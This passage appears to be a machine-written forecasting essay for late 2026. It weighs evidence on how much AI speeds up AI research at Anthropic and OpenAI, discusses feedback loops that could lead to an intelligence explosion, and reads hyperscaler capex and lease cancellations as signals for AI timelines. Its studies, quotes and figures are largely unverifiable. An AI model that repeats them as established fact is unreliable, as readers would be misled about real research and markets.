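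Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use of them. This could mean the extra apps are poor or that customers take time to find them. Their data leave out most software that companies build for their own use, which includes the code that AI companies use for research.

### Checking the next trial

1. Find out when people did the work. Most of the tasks in METR's first trial date from February and March 2025, so by December 2026 the tools were about 21 months old. At four months per doubling, METR's time horizon grows by about five doublings in that time. None of the four studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.
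2. Ask how well the developers knew the code and the tools. At He's company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Practice had the opposite effect. Developers gained about 12% when they first started using AI and doubled their output only after about nine months, so a trial of a few weeks could miss most of the gain.
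3. Look at what the researchers counted. Time on a fixed task is hard to inflate. Counts of code or pull requests measure activity, and releases come closer to a finished product but say little about its quality.
4. Count the people who refused, the tasks they held back and the tasks they never finished. If many did so because they wanted to keep using AI, treat the measured speed-up as a minimum.
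5. Compare the work with AI research. Experiment code is often new and written for a single use, so AI should help more there than in a million-line library. A company's main training system may be closer to that library. METR's trials also left out choosing experiments and waiting for computing power.

Even AI companies' public code may be a poor guide to their private work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests. That is a minimum, because people can use AI without leaving a trace. At one company, where the researchers could see internal labels, the share was about 90%.

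### A result that would count against near-term automation

The most informative trial would take place in 2027 and use the best agents available. Participants would be engineers or researchers at an AI company, or people doing very similar work, with at least six months' practice using agents. Some tasks would take several days, and nearly everyone invited would agree to work without AI when randomly assigned to. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the speed-up fell below 1.5 times, forecasts of research automation by the end of 2028 should move much later.

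That threshold is low compared with what forecasts of fast AI progress imply. The fourfold coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported by August would cut the time for a task by 75%, while a speed-up of 1.5 times cuts it by a third. A trial as precise as METR's first would easily distinguish the two. Recruiting participants would be harder. In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, so participants would need high pay or the trial would have to be short. METR is considering both, along with giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

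Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives research automation a 50% chance by the end of 2028. They put the probability that such a trial shows a speed-up below 1.5 times at 5% if automation is coming by then and 30% if it isn't. That result would have a likelihood ratio of 6 against automation by then and would cut their estimate to about 14%. Any other result would raise it to about 58%. The rise is small because the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found could still hold back automation despite a large gain in coding.

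Another slowdown among expert open-source developers would be weaker evidence, but with late-2026 tools it would count for more than the 2025 result. METR expected newer AI to help in that setting, so a careful repeat that still found a slowdown could justify a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of longer timelines. The ratio should be close to 1 if the trial used tools from early 2026 or lost many of its most enthusiastic AI users.

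## Checking whether AI is speeding up AI research

A randomized trial measures how much faster one developer finishes one task with AI. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 depend on a company-wide claim that AI help already makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as they otherwise would. That figure rests on METR's November report. If the claim is wrong, Lifland and colleagues would have good reason to return to roughly the dates they gave in August, which were one to three years later than their current ones.

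### Productive staff and fast progress

Making staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up AI progress by much less than 1.7 times. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which need more chips whether or not the staff work faster. The rest comes from better methods, and finding those takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. A simple formula shows the effect:

pace of progress = ½ + ½ × (staff productivity)^0.4

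Both sides of the equation are multiples of their values without AI. The first half represents growth in training compute, which continues as before. The second half represents better methods, and its exponent is below 1 because faster staff still share the same computing power. With these illustrative values, staff who are ten times as productive speed up progress by 76%, close to Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of about 70% for engineers ten times as fast.

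| Staff productivity compared with no AI | Pace of progress compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.12 times |
| 2 times | 1.16 times |
| 4 times | 1.37 times |
| 9 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 1.85 times |

On these assumptions, a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires staff who are about nine times as productive. Sustaining that speed-up is harder still, because each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last. Similarly, METR wrote in the opening of its report, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it considered a large acceleration surprising in advance, since other inputs would probably have to grow enormously to produce one.

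### What staff say and how much code they write

Anthropic's staff do report gains of that size. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express noted that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Developers in METR's first trial overrated their speed by a factor of 1.5. Dividing 12 by that factor leaves 8, and the formula then gives a pace of about 1.65 times. Dividing 12 by 3 instead gives a pace of only 1.37 times.

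Nobody knows how much to discount these survey answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Respondents may also be describing only the part of their job that AI helps most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold gain strictly. The company would have to value its current AI help as much as having no AI but staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had.

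Counts of code don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure volume rather than productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' total output, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

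Eight times the code is far from eight times the research. If coding was a third of the work, and code and other work have fixed weights in producing output, then eight times the code multiplies total output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If half of the code was padding, it multiplies output by only 1.6. Neither increase would speed up overall progress by more than about 16%, so the code data from the spring fall far short of the claim about October.

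### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Its main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the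 Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. The speed-up that forecasters need is the part caused by AI, which depends on both numbers:

| Measured acceleration | AI caused half of it | AI caused 80% of it |
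|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest version) | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 times (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The 1.7 in the forecasts is one cell of this table. The public benchmark data isn't enough to single it out, and METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish. It wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

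METR thinks that other causes played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of it now. But 1.9 is an average over the whole year. If the pace was steady, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which would be a coincidence. If they didn't fade, the current pace should be well above 1.9. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen recently, and scores for Anthropic's next models should help show whether the overall pace has risen too.

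METR looked for limits on methods, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found no evidence that any would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in the result. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis, outsiders can't tell how close any limit is.

Anthropic's private estimate was already near METR's before the assessment ended. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"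 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Most of its team members who saw the non-public evidence concluded that the pace had about doubled. Even a reader who trusts METR should keep substantial probability on the 1.4 row, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times the old one.

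### What OpenAI's figures imply

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily, so the company's progress is a useful check on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The average researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

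Yet OpenAI's progress has barely sped up. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. Even if AI caused 80% of the difference, it would be speeding up progress by only about 14%. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

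OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team does as well with AI and 60% of its people as it did with all of them and no AI, each person is about 1.67 times as productive. That is almost exactly the 1.7-fold productivity gain that the forecasters' claim is often confused with. For a gain of that size, the formula gives 1.11 times the pace without AI, close to the 1.14 above.

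The answer about computing power gives a similar result. If better methods depend on computing power with an exponent of 0.6 (the remainder after labor's 0.4), losing 30% of computing power is as bad as losing a speed-up of 1.12 times. Two survey questions and an index that OpenAI computed separately all suggest that AI was adding 10% to 15% to OpenAI's progress. This agreement is only suggestive, because the formula's inputs are illustrative. The true gain would also be smaller, because a team choosing which colleagues to lose would keep its best people.

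Staff accounts of where ideas come from are also consistent with AI speeding up research only modestly. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions with the company's Codex agent, and one said it had contributed important ideas. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions, but a pretraining specialist doubted this would last long.

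The strongest objection to using OpenAI as a check is that agents may have become very useful only this autumn. Their effect would then barely show yet in the index figure, which averages over more than a year. The median researcher's daily agent spending rose from $1,500 to $2,400 between September and October. OpenAI wrote in September that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

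Considering both companies, an outsider could reasonably estimate that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7, with Anthropic nearer the top of that range. For the industry, 1.3 or 1.4 seems a reasonable central guess, well below the figure used in the shortest forecasts.

### Other causes of faster progress

Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up with its rivals. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the company's earlier progress may have been understated, which would inflate the latest figure. Naam attributes most of the speed-up to catching up, and the drop to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included fits his view. But a company that is only catching up shouldn't pass the leader, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by five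 points. Anthropic can no longer gain by copying methods that rivals have already proved, so its pace should fall toward theirs if catching up was the main cause and stay high if AI was.

Tuning to benchmarks would also raise scores without making research faster. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its internal tests, so that its own index shows more progress than Epoch AI's would. To check this, researchers can compare the two indexes on the same models after release, then test those models on questions written after their training ended. METR worries more broadly that gains on tasks a program can grade may not carry over to messier work. It also noted a bias in the other direction, because its index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

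The effect of more spending is harder to separate from the effect of AI help. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, and it had the company's figures, which are better evidence than outsiders' guesses about the size of Claude Mythos Preview. The other possible causes are hiring, which one Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest factor, and spending on the agents themselves. If the speed-up depends on using ever more agents, it will last only while the budget grows. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 a year, and six more months of 62% monthly growth would raise that to about $11 million. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but growth at that rate can't last long. A forecaster can therefore check whether progress stays fast once agent budgets level off.

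A change of method can also speed up progress. When Epoch AI examined the faster trend that began in 2024, three of its four measures showed acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to drive it. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. This didn't require AI to do AI research. METR found that the unreleased models made a lasting change in Anthropic's trend more plausible than a one-time jump, but a steeper trend alone doesn't establish that AI is speeding up the research.

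### How strong the feedback loop is

Suppose AI is speeding up research. Whether the process can then run away depends on how much extra progress each unit of progress produces by making the next round of research faster. If we call that amount r, then:

pace of progress = pace without feedback ÷ (1 − r)

When r is 0.2, the feedback adds 25% to the pace. As r approaches 1, the pace grows without limit, and at 1 or above the loop sustains itself even without new chips or money. Economists model in more detail whether the feedback could be strong enough for this, and in July Whitfill and Cunningham published a note for METR about a paper on the question.

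Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2 and AI is making progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, which agrees well with OpenAI's data. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.7 times, implies an r of about 0.41. The loop would then be two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but it would still have to become about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself.

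So METR's finding doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has started, and Naam's estimate doesn't rule out an SAR in 2027. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line method assumes no further acceleration. Forecasts of what happens after an SAR do depend on r rising, which it should as AI takes over more of the work. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but because of diminishing returns he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. His main evidence that autonomous self-improvement isn't close is OpenAI's internal data, in which models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. He adds that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks but completed none alone.

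The most useful number to follow would be the rate at which r changes. If AI's speed-up went from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 in November, as Lifland and colleagues assume in one version of their model, r rose from 0.17 to 0.41 in six months, and at that rate it would reach 1 in early 2028. Adding the May figure made their model's dates later, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution than the model usually produced when fitted only to the November figure. If r had instead risen from 0.35 to 0.41 over those six months, it would take years to reach 1 at that rate.

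### Results that would count against the claim by mid-2027

In the next two or three quarters, the companies or METR could publish several results that would weaken the claim that AI is speeding up overall progress by about 1.7 times.

| Result | Why it counts against the claim | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's index rises less than 18 points a year from November 2026 | 1.7 times Epoch AI's 14 points would be about 24 | A training pause |
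| Anthropic's pace falls to about the industry's now that it leads | Catching up explains most of its speed-up | A deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI's staff would still give up only about 40% of their team | Staff nine times as productive would give up 89% | The question is hypothetical |
| A second outside assessment credits AI with less than half of the acceleration | At 1.9 times overall, AI's speed-up would be below 1.45 | The assessors look at a different company or period |
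| Public discoveries of better algorithms come no faster | The claim is that AI helps people find better methods | Companies keep their best methods secret |

For the last row, an update could use the same public records of discoveries in algorithms, cybersecurity and mathematics that Cunningham and Rush at METR have already examined.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' loss on unseen text after pretraining alone, which is more informative about research than benchmarks are. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then fell a lot by GPT-6.2 and further in an unreleased model. The recent drop is evidence of faster progress, but it would no longer be if the loss stopped falling over the next few models. The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, the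 test text is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the weeks after November 5. An estimate below 1.5 would be strong evidence, because it would contradict the story that makes Anthropic look furthest ahead. An estimate of about 2 would be weak evidence unless Anthropic also released the data that METR couldn't publish.

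To see how much one of these results should move a date, suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is speeding up progress at the leading companies by 1.5 times or more. They put the chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 at 60% if that is true and 10% if it is false, which gives 40% overall. They also think the chance that OpenAI's index rises less than 18 points a year is 15% if the speedup is that large and 60% if it isn't. These inputs are illustrative. Seeing the index rise that slowly would lower their belief in the speedup to 27% and their chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 to about 24%. A pause at OpenAI would make a slow rise much more likely even if the speedup were that large, so the reader should decide before the figures come out how long a pause would make the result uninformative.

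## Reading data-center lease cancellations and capital spending plans

However much AI helps with research, experiments still run on chips that someone has to buy, house and power. METR found no sign that a lack of computing power would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months. After that, progress depends heavily on what a few hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, are spending now. Five of them held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and AI developers rent much of their computing power from them.

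### From a spending plan to a model

Every quarter, these companies publish guidance, a forecast of their capital expenditure (capex). A company first secures a site and electricity, often by signing a preliminary agreement that later becomes a lease. Then it or its landlord builds the data center. The chips go in last, and that step can be quick. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the company's Atlanta site needed about 90 days to go from delivery to real work. After that, a developer still has to train, test and release a model.

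Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long each step takes at different levels of investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing power | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
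| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cut in chip orders can affect models within a year or so, while a cancelled lease or building affects them two or three years later. Developers can reduce the effect of a cut for a while. Epoch AI thought they could keep making training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their computing power. They can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

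The delays in the table slow growth even when nobody cuts back. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of delay, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It said the effect could be half as large. So far, builders have been faster than the usual delays suggest. xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

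### How much delay a cut can cause

Because computing power grows so quickly, a single loss costs surprisingly little time. If capacity grows by a fixed factor each year and a share of it never gets built, then:

delay in years = log(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ log(growth factor)

Newly added AI capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year, which gives these delays:

| Share of the industry's planned capacity lost | Delay |
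|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days |
| 10% | 6 weeks |
| 25% | 4 months |
| 50% | 9 months |

A lasting fall in the growth rate of computing power delays progress much more. Effective compute is the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the gains from better methods. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.6 years. If computing power grows only twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the same gain takes about 3.9 years.

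The delay is about 16 months if growth slows immediately, or under 10 months if chips already on order keep growth at fivefold for one more year.

The example assumes that methods keep improving at the same speed with less computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that experiments limit the discovery of better methods, so progress on methods slows in proportion to the growth of computing power. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of METR's time horizons.

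| Yearly growth in computing power | 1,000-fold gain if methods keep their pace | 1,000-fold gain if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 2-fold | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then projected one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates are outdated because they assume time horizons double every seven months, and horizons have since grown faster, but the proportional slowdown doesn't depend on the dates. The researchers also tested whether horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that they roughly do, with some flattening at the top. They did not call this decisive, but if the flattening is real,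 the delays would be longer.

The model also excludes the feedback from AI-driven research that the shortest forecasts depend on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concluded that there was a good chance that limited computing power would not prevent this feedback. The right-hand column is therefore closer to an upper limit on the delay for anyone who expects AI to take over most research.

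### Microsoft's cancelled leases

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data-center capacity. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that the analysts had also learned that Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt at larger sites expire and had stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases. The analysts suspected that Microsoft had more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation.

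Microsoft replied that it was still on track to spend over $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending that June, though it might "strategically pace or adjust" its plans in some areas. Shares in the power equipment suppliers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell. Gizmodo's *Analysts Notice Microsoft Quietly Cancelling Data Center Leases* presented the news as another sign that big technology companies were nervous about their investment in AI.

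TD Cowen's analysts changed their explanation for the cancellations within three days. On February 24 they wrote that OpenAI, Microsoft's largest AI customer, was moving toward other suppliers such as Oracle, and that the overall effect on demand for data centers was neutral. A month later they estimated that Microsoft had cancelled or deferred 2 gigawatts of projects in the US and Europe, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen*. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reported that by then Google was taking over the space abroad and Meta was doing so in the US.

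Commentators who played down the cancellations also missed part of the story. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* compared the first couple of hundred megawatts with the estimated 20 gigawatts that Microsoft had leased, and concluded that more than 98% was unchanged. But the 2 gigawatts in the March note would be a tenth of that total. The 20-gigawatt estimate also looks high, since Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to reach only 12–13 gigawatts by 2028. After the pause, Patel cut that forecast by roughly a quarter, to about 9.5 gigawatts.

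Microsoft did pull back. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, called it "The Big Pause". Nadella said he didn't want to build mainly for one customer, in the wrong places, or around a single generation of chips that would soon be out of date. He had an interest in making the pause sound deliberate, but Microsoft's later behavior supports his account. By November 2025 he was describing capacity constraints, and Microsoft was renting from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Its Atlanta site had become the world's largest AI data center in October, by Epoch AI's count, and remained the largest for about two months.

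Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Microsoft's own spending rose by only about 30%, while each of the others raised theirs by at least 80%. The news of Microsoft's lease cancellations was therefore useful evidence about its position among its rivals, but poor evidence about AI progress. Once other companies took the sites, the likelihood ratio in favor of slow progress should have been close to 1.

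### DeepSeek and the January 2025 share fall

Technology shares had already fallen a month earlier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said rivaled American ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors asked whether companies were spending far too much on data centers. Capital spending kept rising, so the fall in shares was also a false alarm about spending, though investors may still have been right that some shares were too expensive.

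The news pointed to shorter AI timelines. If a developer can get the same ability from less computing power, methods are improving faster than people thought. In the worked example, if methods improve fourfold a year instead of threefold, a 1,000-fold gain takes 2.3 years instead of 2.6. The news could have lengthened timelines only if cheap models had reduced developers' revenue enough to shrink the next round of investment.

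### Spending plans in late 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked the four companies' guidance through the year. Where a company gave a range, this table uses the middle of it:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | Up to 21% |
| Meta | $125 billion | $140 billion | 12% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $180 billion | $200 billion | 11% |
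| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| All four | About $645 billion | $730 billion | About 13% |

The only cut in October was Microsoft's, from $175 billion in July to $170 billion, or less than 3%. Fitzgerald counts Microsoft's $170 billion toward 2026, but Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so the totals may mix two periods. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

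Growth in computing power could slow even if the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 70% a year since. New AI capacity grew about 2.5 times a year over the same period, which suggests that each dollar bought about 1.45 times as much computing power as the year before. An increase from $730 billion to $1 trillion is only 37%, so with the same gain per dollar, new capacity would roughly double in 2027 instead of growing 2.5 times.

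Spending by other companies could close much of that gap. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027. Adding SpaceX raises the growth in spending to about 56% and the growth in new capacity to about 2.3 times. But a plan to triple spending in a year is much less certain than guidance from companies that have met similar targets before.

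### Signs of financial strain

The companies' ability to pay has weakened faster than their spending plans. Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's business after capex, was negative in the third quarter at Amazon (−$33.5 billion), Alphabet (−$9.1 billion) and Meta (−$2.1 billion), and positive only at Microsoft ($18.6 billion). Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and exceed their cash by about $163 billion.

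The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value when investors reacted badly to their October results. Alphabet fell 13%, partly because growth in search revenue was slowing. A fall in share prices matters to AI progress mainly if it makes money harder to raise. Companies that pay for data centers out of profits can ignore their share price for a while, but Alphabet and Meta are about to sell shares.

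None of this has yet reduced the computing power on order. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four years of capital spending at its current rate. Commitments of that size make a sudden stop difficult, so a drop in new commitments would be a better early sign of a retreat than a drop in this year's spending.

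About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. So its spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to about $11 billion, while total spending rose. That could mean less capacity in 2028 and beyond. Or Microsoft may now be renting buildings that neoclouds put up, which would leave the industry's total unchanged.

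Some people would treat a crash as strong evidence about AGI itself. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued in December 2025 that a burst bubble would show that optimism about AI had been misplaced. The essay also said that there was very probably a bubble and that it would certainly burst eventually. Someone that confident of a crash learns little when it comes, and should become slightly more optimistic about AI each year without one. A commenter on the essay added that investors were pricing AI as an ordinary improvement in office software, not as AGI. If so, a crash would show that AI had disappointed as office software, which is weaker evidence about AGI.

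### Lost demand or limited supply

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the third quarter, below the $50 billion it had told investors to expect. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 5%. Microsoft blamed the shortfall on neoclouds that had delivered capacity late, and expected to spend the rest in the first half of 2027. Revenue from Azure, its cloud business, rose 48%. This suggests that supply was limited and that the delay will last months.

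| What to check | If demand has fallen | If supply is short |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that a company gives up | Stay empty | Rivals take them |
| Cloud revenue | Growth slows along with spending | Growth stays high and customers wait |
| Guidance | The total falls | The same total moves to later quarters |
| Price of renting chips | Falls | Holds or rises |

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the right-hand column. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year and Amazon's grew 39%. Alphabet said customers wanted more data-center capacity than it could provide. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

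A supply limit still slows AI progress, and rising capital spending can hide it because money spent on higher prices buys no extra computing power. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed part of next year's increase in capital spending to higher memory and storage costs. Counts of chips sold are therefore a better measure of added computing power than dollars spent.

Electricity and permits can also delay data centers. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected reviews to be less of an obstacle now. War can also interrupt supply. In April, an analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the build-out but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf. OpenAI plans one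 of its largest sites in the United Arab Emirates.

Construction schedules can also produce an apparent stall. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in Epoch AI's list of planned sites, Colossus 2 was due to set the record in July 2026, and no site is due to beat it until October 2027, when a Google site should nearly double it. Another site should then beat Google's record by 75% within weeks. So if the largest data center next summer is no larger than it was a year earlier, that would match the existing plans and wouldn't be new evidence of a slowdown.

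### When to take a cut seriously

At the current pace of growth, the industry would have to lose about 37% of its planned capacity to fall six months behind. No single company's cut is likely to do that. Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for about 30% of the four companies' plans. Even if it stopped spending entirely and nobody replaced that spending, the delay would be under five months.

The next useful date is the round of results in late January and early February 2027, when Alphabet has promised details of its 2027 spending. A cut should count as serious if all of these are true:

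- the four companies' combined plans for 2027 come to less than about $800 billion, or at least two of them later cut their plans by a fifth or more
- cloud revenue growth slows in the same quarters, so late deliveries can't explain the cut
- no other company takes over the released sites and chip orders within about six months

At $800 billion, spending would grow by about 10%, and new capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.5. Such a cut should barely change a forecast for 2027, because the chips for that year's models are already in place or on order. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and expects the cut to delay it by about ten months. The chance by the end of 2029 then falls to about 42%. A forecaster who expects AI to find better methods without more chips should use a shorter delay.

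A serious cut would also be evidence about AI itself, since these companies see orders from AI customers before anyone else. If, for illustration, the chance of such a cut in 2027 is 5% when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favor of slow progress. Weak AI sales could cause both a cut and flat revenue, so a reader who has already lengthened their timeline because of flat revenue should use a much smaller ratio for the cut.

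## Reading flat revenue and failed company deployments

Weak sales could mean longer timelines for two reasons. Customers who won't pay for a better model may find it less useful than its test scores suggest, which is evidence about its capability. Weak sales also leave developers with less money for computing power, which slows the next models regardless of why sales are weak.

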